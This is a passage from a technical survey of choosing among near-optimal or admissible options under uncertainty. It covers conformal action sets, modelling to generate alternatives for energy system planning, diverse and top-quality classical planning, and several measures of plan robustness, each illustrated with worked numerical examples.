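| Strong single recommendation | 1 | 96% | 35% |
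| Conformal sets based on it | 1.49 | 97% | 82% |
| Weak single recommendation | 1 | 35% | 35% |
| Conformal sets based on it | 3.45 | 100% | 100% |

Such a guarantee can mean little. In the last row, the sets always contained a best treatment because they contained nearly all the treatments. Unlike a worst-case value, this kind of coverage does not limit how bad the other treatments in the set may be.

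The method was also applied to records of 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment with six hormone doses. As the share of random treatments fell, the high doses left the sets first and the middle doses stayed. On 32,480 trauma records, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion, the estimated results were close to those of the doctors. Both applications rely on past records, and the estimates assume that the recorded characteristics account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

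Applying these sets visit after visit would weaken the guarantee. If the set at each of four visits has a 90 per cent chance of containing a best treatment, the chance that all four do could be as low as 60 per cent. The best treatment at the first visit also depends on the choices at later ones, which the method does not model.

Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, deal with repeated decisions in recommendation systems, where each suggestion can change what the user wants next. A learned score ranks the items, and the system keeps those that pass a threshold. It then checks whether the set contains at least one item from a proxy target, an observable stand-in for the truly valuable items. If the set misses the target, the system loosens the threshold, and otherwise it tightens it slightly. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a constant adjustment size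 $\eta$, the observed miss rate after $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{W+\eta}{\eta T},$$

where $W$ is the width of the range covered by the starting threshold and the scores needed for a hit. If $W$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.011 after 1,000 steps. After 20 steps the bound is 0.55, which is too wide to be useful.

This result holds even while the scores and the user's behaviour change, but it covers only the average number of misses. The system could miss every time in one rare state and still meet its target. The result also concerns the proxy, so it applies to the best items only if the proxy is close to them.

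Si and Wei split the loss at each step into two parts. The filtering loss is the gap between the best action overall and the best action in the set, and the selection loss is the gap between the best action in the set and the user's choice. The total discounted loss is the average of the two losses' sum across the states visited, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. A set that always includes the best action can still allow the worst possible result. In the waiting example, the filtering loss is zero because the set contains the best action, but the selection loss is 1 on every visit, so the total is again 100.

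For a session with a fixed number of steps, they also bound the total loss, under further conditions on how accurately the proxy and the scores reflect true values. One term in the bound is the product of the number of steps, the miss rate and the largest loss a single action can cause. In a session of 20 steps with a miss rate of 0.1, that term is 1 if a bad action loses at most 0.5. If a bad action can ruin the whole session, for a loss of 20, the term is 40. That is twice the most the session could earn, so the bound gives no useful guarantee against irreversible mistakes.

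Si and Wei tested two versions of the method in simulators built from two recommendation datasets. In each of 19 configurations, at least one version's recommendations were 1.11 to 5.21 times as diverse as those of the best of four rival methods, with sets that were no larger. No real users took part, and diversity is not the loss that the theorem bounds.

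## Finding whole plans that cost little more than the best one

A set-valued policy lets the user choose again on every visit to a state. Someone planning a country's power stations has less freedom, because each station lasts for decades and its value depends on what else gets built, so they need alternatives to the whole plan. The usual way to find these is modelling to generate alternatives, which Brill, Chang and Hopkins applied to land use. Viens and colleagues describe a revival of interest in the method over the past fifteen years, notably for planning electricity grids.

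The procedure has two steps. The planner first solves the model for its lowest cost, $C^*$. The planner then chooses a slack $\delta$, accepts every feasible plan $x$ with

$$C(x)\le(1+\delta)\,C^*,$$

and searches among these plans for ones that differ in ways people care about. The accepted plans make up the near-optimal region.

### Wind and solar on an island

Suppose an island needs 100 units of generating capacity. A unit of wind costs 1 and a unit of solar costs 1.1, and for simplicity both meet the need equally well. The cheapest plan is 100 units of wind. With a slack of 5 per cent, the planner accepts any amounts of wind, $w$, and solar, $s$, that satisfy

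$$w+s\ge100,\qquad w+1.1s\le105.$$

On a graph these plans form a triangle with three corners.

| Corner | Wind | Solar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Most solar | 50 | 50 | 105 |
| Most wind | 105 | 0 | 105 |

So the island can replace half its wind with solar at 5 per cent extra cost, but every acceptable plan includes at least 50 units of wind. If the slack rises to 10 per cent, an all-solar plan qualifies, so the minimum for wind falls to zero.

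The range for each technology shows little about which amounts can be combined. Solar can range from 0 to 50 units and wind from 50 to 105, but a planner who builds 50 units of solar must build exactly 50 of wind. With 25 units of solar, wind can range only from 75 to 77.5.

Because the model is linear, any blend of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. The plan halfway between the first two corners has 75 units of wind and 25 of solar, and costs 102.5. The methods that map the whole region depend on this property, called convexity. The property does not hold when the planner can only build whole power stations.

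### Searching in different directions

A national energy model can contain millions of variables, most of them hourly operating decisions. The planner therefore picks a few quantities, such as the total capacity of each technology, and gives each a weight. The solver finds the plan with the highest or lowest weighted total within the cost limit. Each search takes about as long as solving the original model, and most methods differ only in how they choose the weights.

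Brill, Chang and Hopkins' method, Hop-Skip-Jump, is designed to find plans that differ from those it has already found. After each search, it adds 1 to the weight of every technology in the latest plan, then minimises the weighted total. On the island, it starts with the all-wind plan, minimises wind and finds the equal split. Wind now has a weight of 2 and solar a weight of 1, and minimising $2w+s$ gives the equal split again, as does every later search.

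Another method finds the minimum and maximum of each quantity. Together with the cheapest plan, these give all three corners of the island's triangle. With more quantities, a region can have far more corners than the number of searches this method runs. Searching with random weights would eventually find every corner, but a planner couldn't tell from the results when to stop.

The method Modelling All Alternatives takes the convex hull of the plans found so far, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and searches outward at a right angle to each face. If a search finds a plan beyond the face, the hull grows; if not, that face is part of the true boundary. The work can grow as the number of plans raised to half the number of quantities. With eight quantities, doubling the number of plans could multiply the work by 16. The practical limit is about eight quantities, according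 to Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*. Users often stop when the hull's volume hardly grows any more, but this does not show how much remains outside it.

### Measuring what is still unexplored

ORACLE, the method that Turan and colleagues propose, keeps two approximations of the region. The inner one, $I$, is the hull of the plans found so far, so everything in it is near-optimal. The outer one, $O$, is a larger shape that contains the whole region. The distance

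$$d=\max_{z\in O}\;\min_{y\in I}\;\max_i|z_i-y_i|$$

measures what is still unknown. For every near-optimal plan, the inner shape contains a plan that differs from it by at most $d$ in each quantity.

At each step, ORACLE finds the point of the outer shape that lies furthest from the inner one. It then solves the full energy model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point. Adding this plan enlarges the inner shape. If the point was not near-optimal, ORACLE also adds a constraint that removes it from the outer shape.

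On the island, suppose the planner knows the region's three corners but not that the region stops at the lines between them. The outer shape is then a rectangle, with wind from 50 to 105 and solar from 0 to 50. The point in it furthest from the triangle, with 105 units of wind and 50 of solar, is 26.2 away. The nearest near-optimal plan, with about 78.8 units of wind and 23.8 of solar, lies on the cost limit, so ORACLE adds that limit as a constraint. The furthest point is now 50 units of wind and no solar, at a distance of 25. The near-optimal plan nearest to it, with 75 units of wind and 25 of solar, lies on the constraint that capacity must total at least 100, so ORACLE adds that too. The two shapes now coincide, and the search ends.

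Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with six power technologies and a slack of 10 per cent. ORACLE reduced the distance to 1 gigawatt after 30 iterations and to the target of 0.1 gigawatts after 144. Random weights and the minimum–maximum method reduced it from 40 gigawatts to only about 4.5 in 200 iterations, and Hop-Skip-Jump barely reduced it.

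Some of that gap reflects what the other methods could prove, since the hulls of the plans found by random weights and by the minimum–maximum method had nearly the same volume as ORACLE's. Even so, Turan and colleagues found that those hulls fell short of the full region by more than the target distance. They also looked for designs that the other methods had missed, and found one that combined moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest plan from the minimum–maximum method had a lot of wind and no solar. But this comparison used only the individual plans from each method, and blends of those plans might have come much closer to the missing design.

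### A faster search for the furthest point

Finding the furthest point becomes slow as the inner shape gains plans. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) removes this bottleneck by using the fact that the furthest point is always at a corner of the outer shape. This is because distance from a convex shape is a convex function, so its value at a blend of corners cannot exceed its value at the furthest of those corners. On the island, checking the four corners of the rectangle is enough.

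G-ORACLE keeps a list of corners and updates it after each cut. It also stores the distance from each corner to the inner shape, and quickly tests whether a newly found plan could have changed that distance. In the main experiment, this test avoided 98.7 per cent of the recalculations for corners that survived a cut.

The experiment used a model of the European electricity system with 34 countries, 2.72 million variables and a slack of 5 per cent. Hajikazemi and Steinke explored eight quantities until the distance was at most 4 per cent of each quantity's range, which took 247 iterations. G-ORACLE found the furthest point in at most 7 seconds at every iteration. The original method took more than 8 hours for the same step at iteration 94, when the distance was still 7.7 per cent. Solving the energy model now took most of the time. Each iteration solved it twice, with median times of 232 and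 159 seconds, or roughly 27 hours over the whole run.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 235.8 GW | 534.6 GW |
| Offshore wind, fixed | 48.7 GW | 159.3 GW |
| Offshore wind, floating | 0 | 78.4 GW |
| Solar, fixed | 183.6 GW | 1,290.0 GW |
| Solar, tracking the sun | 0 | 964.1 GW |
| Gas turbines | 219.9 GW | 365.7 GW |
| Battery storage | 0 | 2,336.1 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 | 163.8 TWh |

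In this model, Europe could do without either floating wind farms or batteries, though not necessarily both, for at most 5 per cent more than the lowest cost. The ranges are exact up to the solver's precision, but the map of combinations is less precise. Its tolerance is 4 per cent, which is about 44 gigawatts for fixed solar panels.

The guarantee also depends on the software. One implementation that used rounded arithmetic lost most of the corners by the end and underestimated the distance in 66 iterations, by up to 0.33 percentage points. Such an error could end the search too early. The implementation that Hajikazemi and Steinke recommend matched exact arithmetic almost perfectly.

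### Plans that are sequences of actions

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. Blending does not work here, because half of one delivery route and half of another do not make a route. Planners list separate plans instead, and the main difficulty is that many of these plans may contain the same actions in a different order.

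Suppose a van must load three parcels, drive to another town and unload them. Loading or unloading a parcel costs 1, the motorway costs 10 and the country road costs 11. The cheapest plans cost 16, and there are 36 of them because the driver can load the parcels in six orders and unload them in six.

Top-k planning returns $k$ plans such that no plan outside the list has a lower cost than one inside it. If $k$ is 10, all ten plans use the motorway and differ only in how they handle the parcels. A plan that uses the country road cannot appear until $k$ reaches 37. The basic definition allows this, so the planner needs an additional rule that treats plans with the same actions as one plan.

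Top-quality planning limits cost rather than the number of plans. It returns every plan that costs at most a chosen factor times the minimum, the same test as for the island. With a factor of 1.1, the limit is 17.6 and the list contains 72 plans, 36 for each route. The unordered version keeps one plan for each collection of actions, which leaves two. A factor of 1.15 raises the limit to 18.4 and admits plans that load a parcel, unload it and load it again. A stricter version also removes these, because a cheaper plan needs only some of their actions.

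In diverse planning, plans must be at least a set distance apart. Distance is often measured as the fraction of actions in either plan that appear in only one of them. The two routes share six of the eight actions that appear in either plan, so their distance is 0.25. Reorderings of the same plan have a distance of zero, so any positive minimum excludes them. Without a cost limit, a planner can make two plans look different by adding useless actions to one of them, so it makes sense to limit cost as well.

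Whether a reordering is trivial depends on the user. If one parcel contains medicine, the order of unloading may be the only difference that matters, and the planner has to account for that order in the costs or the distance measure.

One way to compute such lists is to find the lowest-cost plan, change the problem so that this plan no longer counts as a solution, and solve it again. The unordered version also excludes every reordering of that plan. Viens and colleagues point to a similar device for problems with yes-or-no variables, the no-good cut, which excludes one combination of choices. Some commercial solvers can also collect several solutions in a "solution pool". If an exhaustive search returns only one plan, this proves that no other plan meets the limit.

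### More than one scenario

A near-optimal region depends on the prices used to calculate it. Suppose a second scenario in which wind on the island costs 1.1 per unit and solar costs 1. The all-wind plan, which was the cheapest before, now costs 10 per cent more than the best plan.

The planner can intersect the two regions to find plans that are near-optimal in both scenarios. With a slack of 4 per cent, no plan qualifies. At 5 per cent, only the equal split does. At 7 per cent, the island can build anything from 30 to 70 units of wind and make up the rest with solar. Each of these plans costs at most 7 per cent more than the best plan for whichever scenario occurs, and the planner can find them without estimating how likely the scenarios are.

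This extra cost, as a percentage of the lowest cost in the same scenario, is a relative form of regret. The smallest slack at which the intersection contains a plan is therefore the lowest worst-case regret any plan can achieve.

### Low-regret pathways for an industrial site

*Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a sequence of investments. It models a German industrial site that needs electricity, steam, heating and cooling, and plans the site's investments from 2025 to 2045 in five-year steps. Seven scenarios describe the future prices of electricity, gas, hydrogen and carbon dioxide certificates. The investments are the same in every scenario, but operators can run the equipment differently once they know the prices.

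The cheapest plan for one scenario could be a poor choice in another. In the scenario with the cheapest gas, a megawatt-hour of gas costs about 64 euros in 2045, including certificates, and a megawatt-hour of hydrogen costs 124. In the scenario with the most expensive gas, gas costs about 238 euros and hydrogen about 121. The plan designed for cheap gas includes no connection to the hydrogen grid, and it costs 30.9 per cent more than the best plan when gas turns out to be expensive.

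The seven plans designed for a single scenario had worst-case regrets of 6.1 to 30.9 per cent. The plan with the lowest worst-case regret, 2.2 per cent, installs boilers in 2030 that can burn gas or hydrogen. They run on gas at first, and the plan adds a hydrogen connection in 2040 while keeping the gas connection.

Schricker and colleagues then explored the plans within regret limits of 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 10 per cent. They described each plan by the capacity of 14 groups of technologies in each of the five investment years. Of these 70 quantities, 58 could vary. Earlier studies mapped the region of plans within the limit for each scenario separately and then intersected the results, but with at most eight quantities. Schricker and colleagues put all seven regret limits into the same model, so every search finds a plan that meets all of them. This makes each search slower, and they recommend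 the older approach when there are many scenarios and few quantities.

Their search covers the range of each quantity and the possible combinations of each pair, rather than all 58 dimensions at once. As in ORACLE, it compares an inner and an outer shape and looks next where the gap between them is largest. For each regret limit, 96 parallel processes ran for 96 hours and completed about 16,000 searches, after which the inner shapes covered at least 98.5 per cent of the total area of the outer ones. A pair of capacities that looks possible on these maps is possible in a single plan, but three or more capacities may still be incompatible.

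At a limit of 2.5 per cent, every plan includes contracts signed in 2025 for a large share of the wind and solar power on offer. From 2030, the site also has its own renewable generation, heat or cold storage, and electric heating and cooling in every plan. It keeps its gas connection until 2045, and producing hydrogen on the site is never necessary.

A small increase in the limit allowed many more options. At 2.5 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points above the minimum, the capacity ranges were on average about 30 per cent as wide as at 10 per cent. At 3.5 per cent, they were about 60 per cent as wide. According to linear programming theory, the gains slow down because the planner makes the cheapest substitutions first and later ones cost more.

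A large part of these ranges is surplus capacity, which a plan adds without replacing anything else. For example, the cost limit leaves room for some hydrogen production equipment that the site would hardly use. At the 2.5 per cent limit, fixing one decision at a surplus level left the other quantities with a median of 58 per cent of their ranges, compared with 87 per cent for decisions that added no surplus.

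These pathways are less flexible than plans in a decision tree because the model fixes every investment in advance. It leaves out, for example, the option of waiting until 2035 to see the price of hydrogen before choosing a boiler. Schricker and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results too cautious. The model also lets the site buy equipment of any size, because convexity rules out minimum sizes and discounts for larger units.

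### Is the region too large to explore?

The number of alternatives can grow very quickly. Viens and colleagues note that if two parts of a network each have several good solutions, every combination of them may be a good solution for the whole network. Ten independent parts with three solutions each would give 59,049 plans. ORACLE and its successor describe the region's shape instead of listing the plans, but their guarantees cover only the quantities the planner selected. In the European test, two plans with the same eight totals could put the wind farms in different countries, and those locations may be what people disagree about.

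Mapping the region also doesn't address most of the uncertainty about the future. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that nobody can model all the uncertainty in an energy transition, and that hundreds of model runs can give a false impression of completeness. They calculate that with 250 independent, normally distributed quantities, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than three standard deviations from its mean. For the industrial site, an eighth scenario could remove plans from the low-regret set but not add any. If any plans remained, they would still share the decisions common to the original set, but fewer decisions might be optional.

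### Choosing the slack

The choice of slack can determine the conclusion. On the island, wind is essential at 5 per cent slack but optional at 10 per cent. At the industrial site, generating renewable power locally by 2030 is necessary at 2.5 per cent slack but not at 10 per cent.

A percentage also depends on which costs the model includes. Suppose every plan for the island must also include 100 for the grid. The cheapest plan now costs 200, so a slack of 5 per cent allows an extra 10 instead of 5. The all-solar plan now qualifies, although neither technology has changed in price. Stating the slack as a sum of money as well as a percentage avoids this confusion.

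Past spending is only a limited guide to how much slack to allow. Schricker and colleagues cite evidence that European electricity systems departed from the cost-optimal solution by more than 40 per cent over 30 years, far more than the slack in most studies. They add that national policy and public acceptance influenced those departures, and that no comparable evidence exists for industrial sites. What countries ended up paying also does not show how much extra they would have agreed to pay in advance. A planner has to ask people about their preferences if the slack is meant to reflect them, and needs evidence about the model's errors if it is meant to cover those.

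Schricker and colleagues suggest computing the region for several cost limits and choosing a limit once the planner can see what each increase makes possible. The planner can also report the slack at which each conclusion stops holding. "The island needs some wind unless costs can rise by 10 per cent" is more useful than "the island needs wind", and it does not depend on a choice of slack.

### Near-optimal does not mean good

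A plan can qualify without having any advantage over the cheapest one. The island's plan with 105 units of wind costs more than the cheapest plan and adds only capacity that the island does not need. It is in the region because the planner limited only cost. Searches that maximize each quantity are especially likely to find such plans.

A factory may want spare boilers in case one breaks down, so removing all surplus capacity would be a mistake. Schricker and colleagues mark surplus capacity in their results but leave it in, because their model does not include breakdowns.

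Elder and colleagues argue more broadly that an energy model cannot justify telling a society what it should do. This applies to a near-optimal region as much as to a single optimum. If islanders object to wind turbines near their homes, the region shows that halving the number of turbines would cost 5 per cent more. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much they mind the turbines, which the model does not include.

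## Measuring how robust each admissible plan is

Every plan in an admissible set has passed the same test, but some pass easily and others would fail after a small change in the model. A planner can measure how robust each plan is in several ways, and these measures often rank the plans differently. A robust plan may be one that never does very badly, one that never does much worse than another plan, or one that stays acceptable even when the model is wrong.

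### Five measures

The lower expectation, which Gamma-maximin uses to pick one plan, can also be used just to describe each admissible plan. A plan's lower expectation does not depend on the other plans.

Maximum regret does. For a plan $a$ it is

$$\max_{P\in K}\;\max_b\;E_P[b-a],$$

which is the most the planner could lose in expectation by choosing $a$ instead of the plan that is best under the true distribution. (Schricker and colleagues used a percentage version for the industrial site, with seven price scenarios in place of the credal set.)

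The robustness radius starts from a reference model and allows it to be increasingly wrong. Let $K_\varepsilon$ be the credal set at distance $\varepsilon$ from the reference. At zero it contains only the reference distribution, and it grows with $\varepsilon$. The radius is

$$r(a)=\sup\{\varepsilon : a \text{ passes its test on } K_\varepsilon\},$$

the distance up to which the plan keeps passing. The test might be that $a$ is the only admissible plan, or that its lower expectation reaches some target.

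The other two measures are shares. A planner with a list of scenarios can set a target and count the share of scenarios in which a plan reaches it. A planner with a credal set can find the part of the set on which a plan has the highest expected utility, and divide its area by the area of the whole set. (With more than three states, the area becomes a volume.)

### The three surviving actions

In the five-action example from Kikuti and colleagues, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are admissible under both maximality and E-admissibility. Across the three states, $a_1$ has utilities 9, 7 and 1, $a_2$ has 0, 5 and 8, and $a_3$ has 5 in every state. The table shows all five measures for these three actions. The radius is calculated by contaminating the reference distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and an action passes the test if its lower expectation is at least 5. For the share of scenarios, each state counts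 as one scenario and the target is 6.

| Measure | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation | 3.3 | 4.3 | **5** |
| Maximum regret | 3.15 | **1.3** | 1.45 |
| Radius for a value of 5 | fails at once | 0.09 | **1** |
| Share of scenarios that reach 6 | **2/3** | 1/3 | 0 |
| Share of the credal set | 22% | **70%** | 8% |

Each of the three actions comes first on at least one measure.

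Regret is always highest at a corner of the credal set, so the regrets are easy to check. For $a_1$ and $a_3$ the corner is (0.1, 0.25, 0.65), where $a_2$ is worth 6.45, $a_1$ 3.3 and $a_3$ 5. For $a_2$ it is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), where $a_2$ is worth 4.3 and $a_1$ 5.6. Someone who has promised a return of 5 therefore has a reason to choose $a_3$, while someone who expects others to compare the choice with the alternatives may prefer $a_2$, which is never worth more than 1.3 less than the best alternative.

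Whether $a_2$ ranks first on regret depends on $a_1$, which the planner may have no intention of choosing. If $a_1$ yielded 10 instead of 9 in the first state, the maximum regret of $a_2$ would rise to 1.65. That of $a_3$ would stay at 1.45, so $a_3$ would rank first even though neither $a_2$ nor $a_3$ had changed. A planner who uses regret should therefore make sure that every option on the list is a real one.

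Plotted with the probabilities of the first two states as axes, the credal set is a hexagon with an area of 0.04375. Action $a_1$ is best on an area of 0.0096, $a_3$ on 0.0033 and $a_2$ on the remaining 0.0308. These shares also depend on the list of options, since adding a near-copy of $a_2$ could greatly reduce its share. They don't reflect the size of the losses either. Action $a_3$ is best on only 8 per cent of the set, but on the rest it is never more than 1.45 behind the best action.

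The radius depends on the target, and we can calculate it from the formula for the lower expectation under contamination. For example, $a_2$ is worth 5.5 under the reference and 0 in its worst state, so a target of 4 gives $5.5(1-\varepsilon)=4$, or $\varepsilon \approx 0.27$.

| Target for the lower expectation | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1 |
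| 5 | fails | 0.09 | 1 |
| 5.2 | fails | 0.05 | fails |

No action is more robust than $a_3$ for targets up to 5, but $a_3$ has no robustness above that. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ also switch order at a target of about 2.6, because $a_1$ has the better worst case (1 against 0) and $a_2$ has the better average. A planner with no firm target should therefore compare the actions' radii over a range of targets.

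### A radius for the walk in the lake district

For the walker, a natural test is whether buying the newspaper and following its forecast is the only admissible plan. Suppose that one plan leads another by $L$ in expected utility under the reference distribution, and that it is $W$ behind in the state that suits it least. With contamination, its smallest lead is $(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon W$, which stays positive as long as

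$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{L+W}.$$

Following the forecast leads each of the two plans without a newspaper by $1.2-c$, where $c$ is the price. Its worst case against always taking the waterproof is rain after a dry forecast, when the walker gets $5-c$ instead of 10. Its worst case against always leaving the waterproof is a dry day after a forecast of rain, with $15-c$ instead of 20. In both cases $W$ is $5+c$, so the radius is

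$$r=\frac{1.2-c}{6.2}=\frac{6-5c}{31}.$$

This agrees with Huntley and Troffaes, whose expression for the smallest lead, $(6-31\varepsilon)/5-c$, reaches zero at the same point. Buying the newspaper and then ignoring it, or doing the opposite, would become admissible only at a higher level of contamination.

The radius is about 0.113 at a price of 0.5, 0.032 at a price of 1, and zero at a price of 1.2. The ordinary analysis leads to the same recommendation, the newspaper, at 0.5 and 1, but that recommendation is much more fragile at the higher price.

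A number such as 0.113 means little to most people, but the imprecise Dirichlet model, here with $s = 2$, can turn it into an amount of evidence. At a price of 0.5, 16 days of records would be enough to make following the forecast the only admissible plan, if their frequencies matched the reference probabilities. At a price of 1, the walker would need more than 60 days.

### One plan, several radii

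Maximality and E-admissibility give the same radius when the test is that only one plan is admissible. Under either rule, this happens exactly when one plan beats every other plan under every distribution. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) make this point about classifiers in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, and the argument carries over to plans. Interval dominance has a stricter condition, so its radius is smaller.

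The way in which the planner lets the model go wrong matters too. Contamination replaces a share of all the probability at once. Another option is to contaminate each chance node separately, so that the newspaper's record of predicting rain and its accuracy after each forecast can all be wrong by the same share. Or the planner can limit how much probability moves from some states to others, a distance known as total variation. These choices give four different radii for following the forecast at a price of 0.5:

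| Rule and type of error | Radius |
|---|---|
| Maximality or E-admissibility, contamination of the whole distribution | 0.113 |
| Interval dominance, contamination of the whole distribution | 0.043 |
| Maximality or E-admissibility, contamination of each chance node | 0.146 |
| Maximality or E-admissibility, total variation | 0.070 |

These figures are on different scales, so a plan with 0.146 is not necessarily safer than one with 0.113. The ranking of two decisions can also depend on the type of error. At a price of 0.6, the walker's decision to follow the forecast has a radius of 0.097 under contamination, while $a_2$ in the five-action example stays the only admissible action up to 0.091, so the walker's decision looks more robust. Under total variation the figures are 0.060 and 0.0625, so $a_2$ looks more robust. Comparisons of radii should use one type of error, preferably one that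 resembles the mistakes the model is likely to contain.

### Whether a large radius is a good sign

The best evidence that radii are useful comes from classification. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) studied a classifier that picks the most probable class for each case, such as a diagnosis for a patient. They define the robustness of a prediction as the smallest contamination that could change it. Each class has a joint probability with the observed features, and if $g$ is the difference between the two highest of these probabilities, the robustness is $g/(1+g)$. This is the walker's formula with $W = 1$, because the loss from choosing the wrong class is at most 1.

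They tested the idea on artificial data with three classes and four features, so they could control the flaws in the training data. Some training sets were small, and some came from a different distribution than the 1,000 test cases. They compared two versions of the radius with five standard measures of uncertainty, including the probability of the predicted class. They conclude that the radii still separated reliable from unreliable predictions when data were scarce or the distribution had shifted, while the uncertainty measures did worse. In the later paper, Detavernier and De Bock report that on benchmark datasets, too, predictions with a larger radius tended to be correct more often, whether the radius was calculated using contamination, total variation or a third type of error.

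This supports using radii to flag doubtful choices. But the results may not transfer to plans, which can run through many steps and partly succeed, because a classifier's prediction soon proves either right or wrong.

Calculating the radius does not require anyone to decide how large the credal set should be, which Detavernier and De Bock see as an advantage. But someone still has to decide whether a radius of 0.113 is enough, and that requires an opinion about how wrong the model may be.

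### Incomplete descriptions of actions

So far the uncertainty has concerned probabilities, but a classical planning model can also be wrong because the description of an action leaves out something the action needs or does. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2013), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, give the example of a robot whose gripper may be faulty. A faulty gripper can pick up light balls but not heavy ones. The gripper may also be dirty, in which case it leaves dirt on every ball.

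The modeler marks each such doubt as a possible precondition or a possible effect and gives it a probability, which is one half by default. With $K$ doubts there are $2^K$ complete models, one for each way of settling them. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal.

In one worked example, a plan has two actions and three yes-or-no uncertainties about them. The first action achieves the goal unless it needs a condition that does not hold. The second action may or may not achieve the goal by itself. It may also have a side effect, but this does not affect whether the plan succeeds. The plan fails only if the first action needs the missing condition and the second does not achieve the goal. This happens in two of the eight possible models, so if all are equally likely, the robustness is 0.75. If the first action needs the missing condition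 with probability 0.9, the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the robustness falls to 0.55.

This calculation assumes that an action whose preconditions are not met does nothing and the plan continues. If one failed action made the whole plan fail, the second action could not serve as a backup, and the two figures would be 0.5 and 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues chose the generous assumption because it lets a planner add backups deliberately.

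A backup action helps only if it would fail for different reasons than the original. The uncertainty is about fixed facts, so an action that fails once because of a hidden fault will fail every time. In one of the test problems, robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Either all robots from a given manufacturer can do this or none can, and the chance that none can is 0.7. Trying the same robot five times leaves the chance of success at 0.3, whereas trying robots from $k$ different manufacturers raises it to $1-0.7^k$, which is 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five.

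Nguyen and colleagues prove that calculating a plan's robustness is #P-complete when all the models are equally likely. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle, which is at least as hard as finding one. To search for robust plans, they represent each uncertainty about the model as a hidden fact that is fixed before the plan starts. An existing planner for problems with hidden facts can then look for a plan that succeeds with the required probability.

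More robust plans were longer and took more time to find. With five manufacturers, the plan for a robustness of 0.3 had 48 actions and the plan for 0.4 had 66. Much of the extra length was unnecessary, because the longer plan used robots from all five manufacturers when two would have been enough by the formula (the paper gives the number as three). In a second problem, with satellites that take pictures, a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed, but the planner did not find one that reached 0.7 within the 15-minute limit. These problems had at most five doubts and therefore at most 32 complete models, far fewer than a realistic description of a workplace would produce. The method also treats the doubts as independent, so it can overstate the value of a backup if several doubts share a cause.

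### Estimating robustness by simulation

When a planner cannot calculate a plan's probability of success, it can estimate it by simulating the plan many times. Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, do this when the initial state is uncertain. They draw $N$ initial states from historical data or an assumed distribution, run the plan from each one, and count the successes, $S$. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the rate given these results follows a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $N-S+1$, from which they take a 95 per cent interval. The planner must still decide what success rate is acceptable.

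The method applies to problems where changes to the chosen quantities can make a plan miss its goal but can't make it impossible to carry out. Traffic lights are an example, since an operator can switch them no matter how many cars are waiting.

In a simple example, a car must travel about 100 units and stop. The slow plan takes 25 units of time and the fast plan takes 17. Engine strength and air drag may each differ from their estimates by up to a given percentage. Percassi and colleagues ran each plan 1,000 times at each setting.

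| Largest error in the estimates | Success rate, slow plan | Success rate, fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The slow plan does better at every setting because the car stays slower and the drag affects it less.

Under this measure, a plan that narrowly misses the goal counts as a failure, which is stricter than most users would want. Percassi and colleagues therefore also calculate the smallest tolerance at which a plan succeeds with a chosen probability, such as 0.9. The user has to define how to measure the distance between where the plan ends and the goal.

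The first realistic test used traffic signals along a main road in Yorkshire. Plans were made for ten weekday mornings, and each was run on 90 scenarios based on sensor data from 8 a.m. in January and February 2022. Success rates varied widely from one day's plan to another. The plans typically needed a tolerance of about 5 per cent for the observed success rate to reach 0.9, but about 20 per cent for the lower end of the interval to reach it. Much of that difference comes from the small sample. If a plan succeeded in 63 of 90 scenarios, the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The true uncertainty may be even larger, because the period included only 15 weekdays and scenarios from the same day are unlikely to be independent.

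The second test used a two-armed robot that bends a jointed object into shape. Percassi and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 15 degrees to the ten angles of the object's starting position, and ran ten plans on 1,000 variations. They write that the plans tend to be robust, but their chart of success rates only goes up to about 0.3, so every plan missed the exact goal most of the time. They say the distribution of errors does not represent any physical system, so the rates show that the method works on such a problem but not how often a real robot would succeed.

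A single rate also doesn't show which conditions a plan can handle. *Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "robustness envelope" for the set of contingencies that a plan can handle without replanning. For the car, the envelope would be the combinations of engine strength and drag under which the plan still gets the car to its target. An envelope needs no probabilities, but it is harder to compute and compare than a single number.

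### The dispute over info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim built a general method, info-gap decision theory, on the robustness radius. The planner starts with a best estimate, sets a required level of performance, and prefers the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still meet the requirement. Ben-Haim intended the method for severe uncertainty, where planners have neither probabilities nor a known limit on how wrong the estimate may be. Planners have used it in engineering, conservation and water management.

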